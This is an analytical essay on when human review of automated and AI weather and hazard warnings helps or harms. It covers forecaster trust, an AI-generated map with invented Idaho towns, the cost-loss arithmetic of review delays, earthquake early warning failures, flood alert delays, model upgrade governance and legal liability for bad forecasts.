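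Trust depended partly on the quality of the guidance. In 2016, when the software assumed that ProbSevere's initial probability would fall in a straight line, forecasters used that probability in only about 5% of forecasts. In 2017 the researchers supplied a predicted trend instead, and use rose to about 30%. Karstens and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that forecasters would trust guidance more if they could see how the software reached its answer and what past cases it had learned from. Greater use doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since a forecaster who accepted all the guidance, including its errors, would also use it often.

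Reviewers need to know when a particular tool is likely to fail. In a student paper on hail forecasts, McCloskey notes that machine-learning guidance for the coming day is on average at least as good as the Storm Prediction Center's human forecasts, but sometimes performs poorly when conditions differ from its training data. After months of good forecasts, people tend to stop checking, so they may miss the errors on an unusual day.

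Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards*, trained their software on 81 days of forecasts from spring experiments and say that it may not be suitable for use all year. A forecaster who saw only a storm and a percentage in October would have no way of knowing about this limit. The team designed the guidance around whole storms instead of separate grid points because forecasters who use the underlying system look at it that way, but they did not test whether this helps people find errors.

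### Invented towns in Idaho

In January 2026 the Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The Washington Post's *‘Whata Bod’* (2026) reported that the map gave a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and showed weaker gusts farther south at "Whata Bod". Neither place exists, and other names on the map were also wrong. Finding these errors took no meteorological skill. The agency confirmed that a local office had used generative AI to make the base map.

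AI Incident Database's *General public of Idaho* dates the incident to Saturday, 3 January. The agency said it corrected the map quickly, but the Post found that the office deleted the original on Monday, the day Post reporters asked about it. According to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*, the replacement also looked AI-generated but had fewer errors.

The office published the map even though it had local staff, the mistakes were obvious, and no tornado was threatening anyone. Either nobody checked the place names or somebody checked them badly. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Post that people without training in checking for invented names will not realise they are making a mistake. She may be right, but it does not seem like much to ask staff to read the labels on a map of their own forecast area.

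One map cannot show how often this happens. A forecast from the Rapid City, South Dakota, office the previous November also had misspelled places and carried the logo of Google's AI model, Gemini, but the agency did not confirm that AI had made it. Even with two suspicious maps, estimating an error rate would require knowing how many maps were made with AI. The Idaho mistake was in the base map, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the wind forecast was wrong. As the meteorologist Chris Gloninger pointed out, a faulty graphic does not discredit AI weather models, which are a different technology.

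### When review does more harm than good

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make the published forecasts worse. Suppose that software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, fixes half of the wrong ones and spoils 1% of the correct ones:

repairs = 50 × 0.5 = 25

new errors = 9,950 × 0.01 = 99.5, or about 100

The public now receives about 125 wrong outputs instead of 50. The reviewer left 99% of the correct outputs alone but still spoiled four times as many outputs as they fixed, because there were far more correct outputs than wrong ones. To do no net harm, the reviewer would have to spoil no more than about one correct output in 400.

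This treats all errors as equal. Review is worthwhile if repairing an error does more than about four times as much good as introducing one does harm. At ten times, the repairs count for 250 and the new errors for about 100, so review is clearly worthwhile. That ratio is easily believable for temperature forecasts if the repairs come in heatwaves and the new errors on ordinary days.

For warnings, the ratio could be much less favourable. Wrongly cancelling a correct tornado warning does about as much harm as adding a missing one does good. If both kinds of change matter equally, the reviewer in this example should not change the software's output. The numbers are invented, and a reviewer would have more to fix if the software got far more than 0.5% of its warnings wrong. But to justify review, an agency has to estimate both how often reviewers correct errors and how often they introduce them.

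### Training, fewer cases and better displays

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs, such as asking a person to check 10,000 outputs. If software picked out the 500 most doubtful outputs, and these included 40 of the 50 errors, a reviewer with the same abilities as before would repair 20 errors and spoil about five correct outputs. The public would then receive about 35 wrong outputs, instead of the 50 it would receive without review.

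The weak point is the ten errors the software did not flag. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not alert them to, and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases will miss every unflagged error. An agency could reduce this risk by adding a random sample of unflagged outputs to the reviewer's queue.

Warnings may already be few enough for people to review. Karstens and colleagues cite an analysis of the most tornado warnings a local office had in force at one time. The peak was five or fewer in about 97% of cases, and they think one forecaster can maintain that many by hand. So the argument that there is too much for people to review is strong for temperature grids but fairly weak for tornado warnings, except in the largest outbreaks.

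There is some evidence that better displays help. When the testbed software was discarding forecasters' changes to storm areas, training solved only part of the problem in 2016. In 2017 the designers removed the misleading controls, which solved it completely and required little training. The forecasters also changed automated areas about twice as often that year, perhaps because they now could. This is evidence that good tools make it easier for forecasters to act when they disagree with the automation, but it doesn't show that they were right to disagree where they did.

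Feedback can also help. Forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory stopped making temperature forecasts worse with their edits once they saw their scores. Harmful edits are the larger problem in the invented example, but this result does not show that scores help people catch rare errors. Stuart and colleagues wanted forecasters to get feedback in nearly real time and career-long training in both the science and the mechanics of forecasting. They also acknowledged that forecasters lacked the time to learn how their models worked. Automation could free up that time if managers did not use the time saved to cut staff or add duties.

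Kramar's habit of finishing his own analysis before looking at the AI model's map is an easy way to practice, and it gives him a view of his own to compare with the map. It takes time, though, and probably suits a quiet morning better than an afternoon with five storms on radar. Overall, the evidence suggests that better working conditions can improve review, but nobody has shown that they improve it enough to justify relying on one person to stop a dangerous error.

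### Planted errors and logged overrides

An agency could test its reviewers by inserting outputs it knows to be wrong into their queue at irregular intervals, with separate software to block those outputs from publication. The share that reviewers caught would reduce guesswork about how often they catch the machine's real mistakes. For warnings, the agency should plant the errors in replayed storms, so that a fake tornado doesn't distract a forecaster from a real one.

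The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who expect a mistake every few minutes will look harder. That makes the test slow. If reviewers catch about half the errors, an agency needs to plant roughly 100 to estimate the share caught to within ten percentage points. At one error in every 200 outputs, reviewers would have to check 20,000 outputs. A national service could review that many routine forecasts fairly quickly, but for warnings it would need many replayed storms and many forecasters.

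The editing log proposed earlier would show how often reviewers spoil good output, which planted errors do not, provided it also captured any changes the software failed to save. Asking forecasters afterwards what they had looked at would be a poor substitute, because Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing expected signals that had not been there.

The agency could use the same test to settle Smith's argument by giving identical planted errors to forecasters who regularly make their own forecasts and to forecasters who mostly approve the Blend, matched for years of service. If the first group caught many more, the agency would have a reason to pay for forecasting practice even where editing no longer improves the average forecast.

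## Delay, missed warnings and false alarms

Human review delays a warning even when the reviewer catches every error. The Weather Company's two hours of review did little harm to a temperature forecast for later in the week, but an earthquake alert delayed by two minutes would be worthless.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a precaution costs C whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss L if it does. If the event has probability p, doing nothing loses p × L on average, so acting is worthwhile when

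p > C / L

The rule comes from work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977, and researchers still use it to judge forecasts. For example, *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, applies it over a range of ratios because people with different costs should act at different probabilities.

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a printer whose presses jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage. Stopping the presses in time costs $200 in lost work, so the printer should stop them whenever the chance of a jam is above 20%. At 30%, for example, carrying on would lose $300 on average, which is more than the cost of stopping. A printer who always acted at just over 20% would stop the presses unnecessarily almost four times out of five, but would still lose less on average than by carrying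 on.

Delay raises the threshold for acting. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies the rule to crews who deal with ice on power lines, and counts a crew as useful only if it sets out early enough to arrive in time. If waiting for approval means that the printer can save only a share s of the presses, the rule becomes p > C / (s × L). The threshold is then 40% if half the presses can still be saved, and no probability justifies stopping if none can.

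False alarms raise it too, if they make people slower to respond next time. Call that future loss T. It arises only when the alarm is false, so the printer should act when

p > (C + T) / (L + T)

Setting T at $100 raises the threshold from 20% to about 27%. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) built a more realistic model in which the share of people who obey a warning depends on the threshold the forecaster chooses.

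T is the hardest of these numbers to find. In a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) writes that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. But warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at prompting action over time. T is therefore probably small when false alarms are rare and explained, and larger when they are frequent and unexplained.

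The same quantities show when it pays to wait for a reviewer. Suppose that software raises an alarm that is right with probability p, and that a perfect reviewer would stop every false alarm but delay the true ones. Review is worthwhile only if the share of the preventable loss given up to the delay is less than

(1 − p) / p × (C + T) / L

If the printer's alarm is right 60% of the time, the printer should wait for review as long as the delay loses less than 20% of the protection. That limit falls to 0.3% if the alarm is right 99% of the time. Real reviewers miss some false alarms and stop some true ones, so they have to work fast enough to stay well within these limits. The limit is higher when the precaution is expensive, as with evacuating a city, and when the software is often wrong.

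### Earthquake alerts

An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly weak P-wave and a slower, more damaging S-wave. An early warning system detects the P-wave and tries to warn people before the S-wave reaches them. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs one such system, ShakeAlert, in California, Oregon and Washington, with nearly 1,700 stations of its own.

The software needs signals from at least four sensors before declaring an earthquake. It then estimates the location and magnitude, calculates how strong the shaking should be at each distance, and marks the area to alert. The MyShake phone app passes on alerts at magnitude 4.5 and above. At magnitude 5 and above, the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system also sends them to phones in the area. The software keeps revising its estimate as more data arrive. In January 2026 it detected an earthquake near Indio, California, and sent its first message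 after 5.9 seconds, with an estimated magnitude of 5.6 (ShakeAlert, 2026). Seven seconds later it had lowered the estimate to 5.1.

Early estimates of a large earthquake's magnitude can be too low. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, examined the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024. The first estimate, after 15 seconds, was 5.6. About five million alerts still reached phones, and the longest possible warning ranged from 5 to 55 seconds at the places with potentially damaging shaking.

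A smaller earthquake east of Carson City, Nevada, four days later left little time for review. The first message went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began (ShakeAlert, 2024), when the shaking had already spread 58 km. Carson City had about two seconds left before the shaking arrived, Reno six and South Lake Tahoe eight. A reviewer who needed ten seconds to check the data and approve the alert would have been too late for all three cities. Minson and colleagues conclude that neither scientists nor emergency managers have time to approve these alerts.

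A reviewer could not prevent most of the false alarms anyway. Minson and colleagues simulated an ideal system that knows an earthquake's final size and location at once. The shaking at any one place still differs from the best estimate by a factor of about two. For a user who suffers damage when the shaking exceeds 20% of the acceleration of gravity, they found:

| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that prove false |
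|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

An alert threshold of 50% misses nearly three-quarters of the damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones that most damaging shaking at a given spot comes from earthquakes that nobody would have expected to cause it there. If damage costs 100 times as much as the precaution, alerting at 50% prevents 28% of the losses. Alerting at 5% prevents 80%, although 79% of the alerts are then false. The lower threshold suits most of the public, because getting under a desk takes only a few seconds, but it would not suit a nuclear plant, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

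People therefore exercise their judgement beforehand, by choosing the threshold. The USGS set ShakeAlert's public threshold below the level at which damage is likely, to allow for underestimates (Lux, Smith and colleagues, *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, 2024). As a result, many people receive alerts they do not need. In June 2026 ShakeAlert overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California. Alerts went to over 1 million people (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, 2026), and phones sounded as far away as Reno, more than 180 miles from the epicentre (Palma, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, 2026). Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Palma that she would rather have an alert and feel nothing than miss one that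 mattered.

Most people may not mind getting an earthquake alert when they feel no shaking. Google surveyed users of its earthquake alerts, and 79% of those who had felt no shaking still rated the alert "very helpful", according to Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*. But people chose whether to answer, and those annoyed by the alert may have switched alerts off instead.

ShakeAlert rarely mistakes other signals for earthquakes. Of the 95 events it estimated at magnitude 4.5 or above between October 2019 and September 2023, Lux and colleagues traced 94 to real earthquakes. Missed earthquakes and slow delivery were bigger problems. The Congressional Research Service report *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* counts 12 missed earthquakes over the same period, seven because the system mislocated them and five because it underestimated them. Wireless Emergency Alerts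 often arrived after the shaking had started.

### The false alert of December 2025

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. The first message went out at 8:07 am (ShakeAlert, 2025). People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on.

According to the preliminary account in USGS (2026), the software misread data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and a fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not good enough. Requiring four sensors to agree works well against independent faults, but three of these faults had a common source.

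Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who received the alert. SFist (2025) put the number at "millions" without giving a source, and the USGS was still waiting for figures from the phone companies that day. The alert went out through the Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. At least one television station reported on the earthquake.

In FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, describes the system as fully automated. Staff were on watch around the clock but could check the data only after the alert had gone out. They found that the alert was false and removed the event from the agency's web pages. The USGS posted a correction on X at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. A faster correction would not have delayed the alert itself. Anyone who had taken cover would have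 realised within a minute or two that no shaking was coming, but would not have known why, and Mackie's note suggests that explaining why matters most for preserving trust.

Graff (2025) reports in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that five members of Congress asked what safeguards the alert system had, and California's governor linked the false alert to federal staff cuts. The Interior Department called the cause "purely technical". Scientists temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which prevented a repeat but probably made the system slower to detect a real earthquake there.

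This was the first time ShakeAlert had alerted the public to an earthquake that did not happen. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* quotes the MyShake team as saying the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. An error-free ten-second check before every alert would have stopped this false alert but delayed more than 170 real ones by ten seconds.

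The threshold also prevents some errors from setting off the loud phone alarms. In March 2026 the USGS's automated detection system listed several more earthquakes that had not happened, but their magnitudes of 3.2 to 3.8 were too low to trigger the alarms, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026).

### The 2023 Türkiye earthquakes

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system detects earthquakes with phones instead of seismic stations. When a stationary phone's motion sensor detects a possible P-wave, the phone sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which combines reports from many phones and estimates the earthquake's magnitude. The system sends a "BeAware" notification for light shaking and a "TakeAction" alert for stronger shaking. The TakeAction alert fills the screen and makes a loud sound even if the phone is silenced.

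Google's Android earthquake alert system was running in Türkiye on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck before dawn. TRT World's *Google admits its earthquake alert system failed to warn millions* reports that the system first estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as one in that range. According to The Decoder, the system sent only 469 TakeAction alerts, its louder warning. TechSpot's *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023 Turkey earthquake* reports that half a million people received the quieter notification, and that about ten million could have received a TakeAction alert, with up to 35 seconds' notice. More than 55,000 people died in the earthquakes. Nobody knows how many of them an alert would have saved, since many were asleep in buildings that collapsed.

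Google published these figures in a 2025 paper in *Science*. According to *Geographical*, Google had claimed in 2023 that the system worked well. Stogaitis's announcement of the *Science* paper describes three successes, including one during a 2025 earthquake in Türkiye, but leaves out the 2023 failure. Because the system is private and issues alerts on its own, the public had to rely on Google to learn of the failure.

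The estimate of ten million comes from Google's engineers, who changed the algorithm and reran it on the first earthquake. The new version should do well on that earthquake because they had studied it before making the changes, so the rerun is limited evidence of how the algorithm would perform in the next one. It is better evidence that the phones had collected enough information for a useful warning. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, a study of a separate phone network that was running during the same earthquake, supports the same conclusion.

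No reviewer could have corrected the first estimate in time. But a second large earthquake followed about nine hours later, and the system underestimated that one too, sending 8,158 TakeAction alerts. In those nine hours, a person could have noticed that the system had rated one of the region's worst earthquakes as minor. There might not have been time to fix and test the software safely, but someone could at least have told users not to rely on it.

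### Valencia and Kerr County

In two recent floods, people had hours to act but lost much of that time to delays in passing official warnings on to the public.

On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency, AEMET, raised its rain warning for parts of Valencia province to red, its highest level, soon after 7:30 am. The regional government controlled mass phone alerts. Its emergency committee met at 5 pm, and the first alert went out at 8:11 pm, more than twelve hours after the red warning. Water had already swept through several towns south of the city of Valencia. The alert told people to avoid travelling but did not advise those on ground floors to go upstairs. More than 220 people died in the province.

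Those times are well established, but the reasons for the delay are not. Regional officials argued that the river authority had failed to tell them how fast water was rising in the Poyo ravine, which flooded many of the worst-hit towns. The authority replied that its data were available and that deciding on alerts was the region's job. It is not clear that automation would have solved this. Software that relayed the red warning at once would have told people about heavy rain, but little rain fell in some of the towns that flooded. To produce a useful alert, a person or software had to combine data on the rain upstream and the flow in the ravine. Still, the alert sent at 8:11 pm was not very clear, and an imperfect one that afternoon would probably have been better than even a clear one at that hour.

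The Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, before dawn on 4 July 2025, killing more than 100 people there. The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon. It issued a flash flood warning for part of the county at 1:14 am and a flash flood emergency, its most urgent category, at 4:03 am. The 1:14 warning went to phones in the area through the Wireless Emergency Alert system without local approval.

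The county also had its own service, CodeRED, which called and texted people who had signed up. At 4:22 am a firefighter asked the sheriff's dispatchers to use it, and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve the request. Some subscribers received an alert about an hour later, and others only after 10 am. The supervisor's approval was required three hours after a forecaster had already decided to issue a warning, and it is hard to think of an error it could have caught that would have justified the delay.

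It is much less clear how many lives a prompt CodeRED message would have saved. Federal alerts had already reached some phones, but many people slept through them or had no signal. Campers at Camp Mystic, where more than two dozen girls and staff died, were not allowed phones. Critics also blamed vacancies at the Weather Service's local office, but the office had extra forecasters on duty that night, and the timing of its warnings does not suggest that short staffing delayed them.

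In both floods, the person in the loop was an official further down the warning chain who knew no more about the weather than the forecaster did. Such officials do know which roads flood and where people are sleeping, and they can turn a warning about rainfall into an instruction. But an agency can let them add this in a second message instead of holding back the first.

### When software relays the wrong message

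Removing people from the later steps creates other errors. On 6 February 2018 the National Weather Service sent out a routine monthly test of its tsunami messages, and AccuWeather's app forwarded it to phones along the US East Coast and elsewhere as a real tsunami warning. AccuWeather blamed a code in the message that it said marked it as a real warning, while the Weather Service insisted that it had issued only a test. The app's software acted on the code without a person reading the text, who would have seen that it was a test.

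The mistake in a 2023 test of the MyShake app was simpler. The developers had publicised the test, but the alert woke users at 3:19 am, seven hours early. Graff reports that a spokesman blamed a time zone mix-up. Both messages were scheduled, so an operator could have checked them days ahead without reducing lead time. Checking each real warning at this stage would be much harder to justify, for the same reason as in Kerr County.

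### How much time each hazard leaves

Earthquake alerts leave no time for review, and tornado warnings leave only minutes. For tornadoes, the software's accuracy matters as much as the time. The testbed software of 2015 was right less than 1% of the time. If the printer's alarm were right that seldom, the limit on acceptable delay would exceed 100%, so the alarm would not be worth acting on without a reviewer. An agency would send automatic warnings only for the storms that its software rated most dangerous, and those warnings would be right more often. Until someone shows that they are nearly as reliable as a forecaster's, waiting for a forecaster's quick decision seems worthwhile, but waiting for a second person's approval does not.

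The time available for review varies in flash floods. A forecaster usually has time to judge a flood warning, and officials may have hours to plan an evacuation, but if a river is already rising, that time can run out while a dispatcher looks for a supervisor. Hurricane forecasts and routine forecasts for later in the week leave ample time for review, so any argument against reviewing them has to be based on accuracy.

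For tornadoes and flash floods, better records could settle much of the argument. Agencies would need to note when the software first crossed the threshold for a warning, when a forecaster saw it, when each person approved it, when phones received it, and when the danger arrived. They would also have to keep the alarms that forecasters rejected, because otherwise nobody can tell how many false alarms review prevented. With these records an agency could calculate what forecasters call relative economic value, a score that *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on rainfall forecasting, uses for warnings of heavy rain:

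value = (baseline expense − forecast expense) / (baseline expense − perfect forecast's expense)

The expenses are the costs and losses of someone who follows the cost-loss rule, and the baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always or never taking the precaution. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that only matches the baseline scores 0. If the agency calculated the score for automatic and reviewed warnings, counting only the losses that people still had time to prevent, it could see which method served people better at each ratio of cost to loss.

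Measuring the loss of trust requires a different kind of evidence, and the false alert of December 2025 could provide some. Some MyShake users received it, and others just outside the alert area did not. Six months later, the alert for the real earthquake near Willits reached more than a million people. The app's operators could estimate how much one false alarm reduces trust by comparing how many people in each group had switched off alerts by then, and by asking both groups what they did when their phones sounded.

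## Who approves the change and who answers for errors

The forecaster on shift makes only the last of several decisions behind a bad forecast that goes out unedited. Earlier, other people upgraded the software, set its output to load into the forecast grid by default, agreed how many forecasters would be working, and signed contracts for models and computers. Any of these decisions can increase the influence of model guidance on what the public reads, but agencies make some much more openly than others.

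### Public comment on the 2026 upgrade

The National Weather Service was fairly open about upgrading the National Blend to version 5.0. Its *Soliciting Comments on the Proposed Upgrade of the National Blend of Models* (2025) listed 19 changes, told users where to see test output, and invited comments from July to November 2025, before the agency decided whether to go ahead. Its *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance effective April 30, 2026* (2026) said the agency would delay the launch if dangerous weather was happening or expected that day. The new version went live on 5 May, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026).

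Six weeks later the National Weather Service had to fix version 5.0 of the National Blend of Models. The agency's *Upgrade of the National Blend of Models to Version 5.0 Bug Fix* (2026) lists errors that include a faulty severe-weather index and a missing time step in one of the text products. Four months of public comment had not prevented them, because outside users can say which products they need but are not well placed to find mistakes in the code.

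The consultation also did not cover one of the AI models used in the version that launched. In July 2025 the agency proposed adding one model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. At launch it also used NOAA's own AIGFS, which went into operation only after the comment period had closed. The launch notice still invited feedback, but by then the agency had set the launch date.

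A larger problem is that the agency asked for comments on the Blend as guidance. Manikin and Rudack, the two officials named as contacts in the notice, wrote the following April that the Blend already served as the official gridded forecast for days 4 to 7. A change to the software is therefore nearly a change to the forecast. For example, where the software once used the average of the corrected wind forecasts as its single figure, version 5.0 may use a higher or lower value, depending partly on the local climate. Someone planning a sailing trip five days ahead now gets a number that reflects this change, and the forecaster at the national desk will probably leave it alone. The public could comment on how the software should calculate the number, but the notice did not invite comments on whether a local forecaster should still have the final say.

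### The agreement on the default

In April 2025, the agency and its employees' union agreed that forecasts for days 0 to 7 would start from the Blend and that forecasters could still edit it. NWSEO (2025) does not mention any public consultation, and no public notice of the policy has been found. The agency may have consulted emergency managers or other users informally. It probably had no legal duty to consult anyone, because US law generally doesn't require agencies to invite public comment on their internal procedures, and choosing what to load into a forecaster's software looks like an internal procedure.

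Still, the agency handled a smaller change differently. In 2026 it invited comments on proposed changes to its national forecast chart, a map that summarises the next three days of weather, and kept the existing chart as the official product in the meantime (National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on Proposed Changes to the Weather Prediction Center (WPC) National* (2026)). The chart affects far less of what people read than the default does.

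Negotiating with the union had some advantages. Forecasters know which local errors the Blend tends to make, and they secured more than a general right to edit. NWSEO told its members that regional labour councils could still negotiate over when offices load the Blend, when they publish, and whether they use the Weather Prediction Center's rainfall forecast instead. A right to edit is worth much less if an office loads the grid at noon and has to publish at one than if it has until four.

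But the union represents roughly 3,500 employees, according to Cusick, and not the people who use the forecasts. Its members have an interest in keeping forecasters' work whether or not the editing helps, and the Northern Territory's temperature scores show that sometimes it doesn't. The protection was also fragile, since a presidential order cancelled the agency's bargaining agreements only four months later.

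### Six months with AICON

Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, gave its forecasters a larger part in approving AICON, its global AI model. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) explain in *AICON* that the model began running around the clock on 2 September 2025. For the next six months, forecasters compared it almost daily with ICON, the agency's physics-based model, and with other models. They concentrated on rain, temperature, wind and pressure over Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead. The agency put AICON into full operation on 2 March 2026 and began basing weather warnings partly on its output.

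The forecasters found AICON about as good as ICON and useful in daily work. It handled rain along weather fronts better than showers and thunderstorms, sometimes exaggerated the effect of mountains, and tended to underestimate strong winds. In a separate comparison with a year of observations, AICON did better than ICON on most surface measurements in the first few days, particularly in summer, but worse on surface pressure beyond about two days.

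The trial was serious but not a very strict test. The forecasters did not score the model, and Göcke and colleagues do not name any result that would have stopped the launch. They also list building forecasters' trust as one of the aims, which makes it harder to treat the same forecasters' verdict as independent. AICON's forecasts changed less from one run to the next than ICON's, and the paper suggests that forecasters may trust such a model more. That could be a problem, because consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

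The best argument for the trial is that the people who issue warnings had half a year to learn where the model fails. They noticed that AICON underestimated strong winds, and it did so again when Typhoon Sinlaku intensified rapidly in the western Pacific in April 2026. ICON's forecast of the storm was too weak, and AICON's was weaker still. A forecaster who had spent the winter watching AICON underestimate gales would have had good reason to doubt its forecast.

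The German forecasters were judging whether AICON was useful as guidance, whereas the American agreement covered what goes into the official grid before a forecaster edits it. AICON could be excellent guidance and still produce a poor forecast to publish unedited on a stormy day, so passing the German trial would not by itself justify making a model the default.

### Authority to warn when a company owns the model

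In the United States, a federal law dating from 1890 makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for weather forecasts and storm warnings, which the Secretary issues through NOAA and the Weather Service. German law gives Deutscher Wetterdienst the job of issuing official weather warnings. The American law does not require a person to write or approve each forecast, so a forecast legally becomes official because the agency publishes it, whether or not a forecaster reviewed it.

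Private companies can forecast too, and AccuWeather warned its clients of the Scotts Valley tornado. But only authorised public agencies can send messages through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system. Google is a partial exception in practice, because it can sound an earthquake alert on millions of Android phones without that system. A company that only supplies a model to an agency gains no authority to warn, so the forecast for Hurricane Isaias was still the Hurricane Center's when forecasters followed Google's track.

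A computing contract can change which tools forecasters use. FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* reports that the Weather Service has chosen Google Cloud as the main provider of its operational supercomputing and expects a full-scale system by the start of 2027. The change could benefit the Warn-on-Forecast System, which aims to speed up warnings for tornadoes, severe thunderstorms and flash floods. That system has run only as a demonstration, partly because it needs a cloud system and the agency had no operational one. Richard Bandy, who directs the agency's Meteorological Development Laboratory, now sees a path to putting such projects into operation. The contract will remove one obstacle to using the new warning tool, but someone should still decide separately whether the tool is good enough.

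Renting computers is less risky for an agency than renting the model. An agency that owns the code can move it to another supplier's computers. If a company owns the code, the agency may be unable to examine the training data, keep last year's version, or stop the company from changing the model during hurricane season. The agency should ask for these rights in the contract before forecasters come to depend on the model. Without them, a service can stop, as the Weather Service's translations did when the contract lapsed.

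The Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* describes a multi-year agreement to assess Google's WeatherNext 3 model in experimental systems, while the agency's severe weather warnings still rely on physics-based models. Any new AI method has to pass the agency's existing validation before forecasters use it operationally.

Errors by publicly owned models can also be difficult to investigate. Deutscher Wetterdienst packages AICON with all the software it needs, so the agency can track exactly which version it ran. But running that version twice on the same data may give slightly different results, because the agency decided that exact repeatability would require too much computing. After a disaster, investigators would need the forecast AICON originally produced, because they could not count on recreating it.

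### Suing over a bad forecast

In November 1980 a storm much stronger than forecast caught lobster boats on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England, and fishermen died. A NOAA buoy in the area had a faulty wind sensor. Their families sued, arguing that NOAA should have repaired the buoy or told mariners it was faulty. A trial judge found the government liable, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in *Brown v. United States* (1986).

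The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but it exempts "discretionary" functions. The appeals court applied this exception because an agency has to choose how much to spend on buoys and how reliable a forecasting service to provide. Congress did not want judges to second-guess such choices through negligence suits.

The Supreme Court later set out the test more clearly in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). A court first asks whether the employee had any choice. If the employee ignored a rule that required a specific action, the exception doesn't apply. If the employee had a choice, the court asks whether that kind of choice can involve public policy, such as weighing safety against cost.

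The decisions to make the Blend the default and to let short-staffed offices leave it unedited would almost certainly pass this test, because managers made both by weighing forecast quality against limited staff. It is much less clear how a court would treat a forecaster who never opened the grid. The government could argue that a forecaster with too much to do has to choose what to check, which is also a choice about limited resources. Under *Gaubert*, it would not have to prove that the forecaster actually considered that choice, only that the choice was of a kind that policy considerations could guide.

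The victim's family could reply that nobody made a decision. They might cite *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), in which a prisoner was hurt when the cable on an exercise machine snapped. A federal appeals court held that the exception would not protect the government if the inspector had simply been lazy or inattentive. An unread forecast looks similar if the forecaster was idle, but less so if the forecaster was busy with five storms on radar. No court appears to have ruled on whether the exception covers an unread forecast.

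A family that won this argument could still lose the case. The Act also bars claims based on misrepresentation, and the government can invoke that bar when someone says they relied on bad information. The family would also have to show that a forecaster who looked at the grid would have corrected it, and that the victim would then have stayed ashore. The first point would be hard to prove without the editing records.

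The test also gives agencies a bad incentive. If the Weather Service required forecasters to check every wind grid before publication, a forecaster who skipped the check would have broken a specific rule, and the government would lose this defence. If the agency only encourages the check, the government probably keeps the defence. I doubt fear of lawsuits is the main reason agencies leave review optional, but their lawyers would have a reason to prefer it that way.

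The Act does not cover the government's contractors, so a family could bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law against the company that supplied the model. The company would probably argue that it had supplied only guidance and that the agency had chosen to publish it. If the government then argued that the choice of model was within its discretion, the family might recover nothing from either.

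### What the L'Aquila court punished

The L'Aquila prosecution was about reassurance given before an earthquake, though people often describe it as a case in which Italy jailed scientists for failing to predict one. Small tremors had shaken the city for months when members of a national risk commission met there on 31 March 2009. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer, on unsound scientific grounds, that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. On 6 April a large earthquake killed more than 300 people.

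Relatives testified that their families used to go outside after a tremor, but stayed indoors that night because of what officials had told them. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific and technical experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six experts, upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the outcome in 2015.

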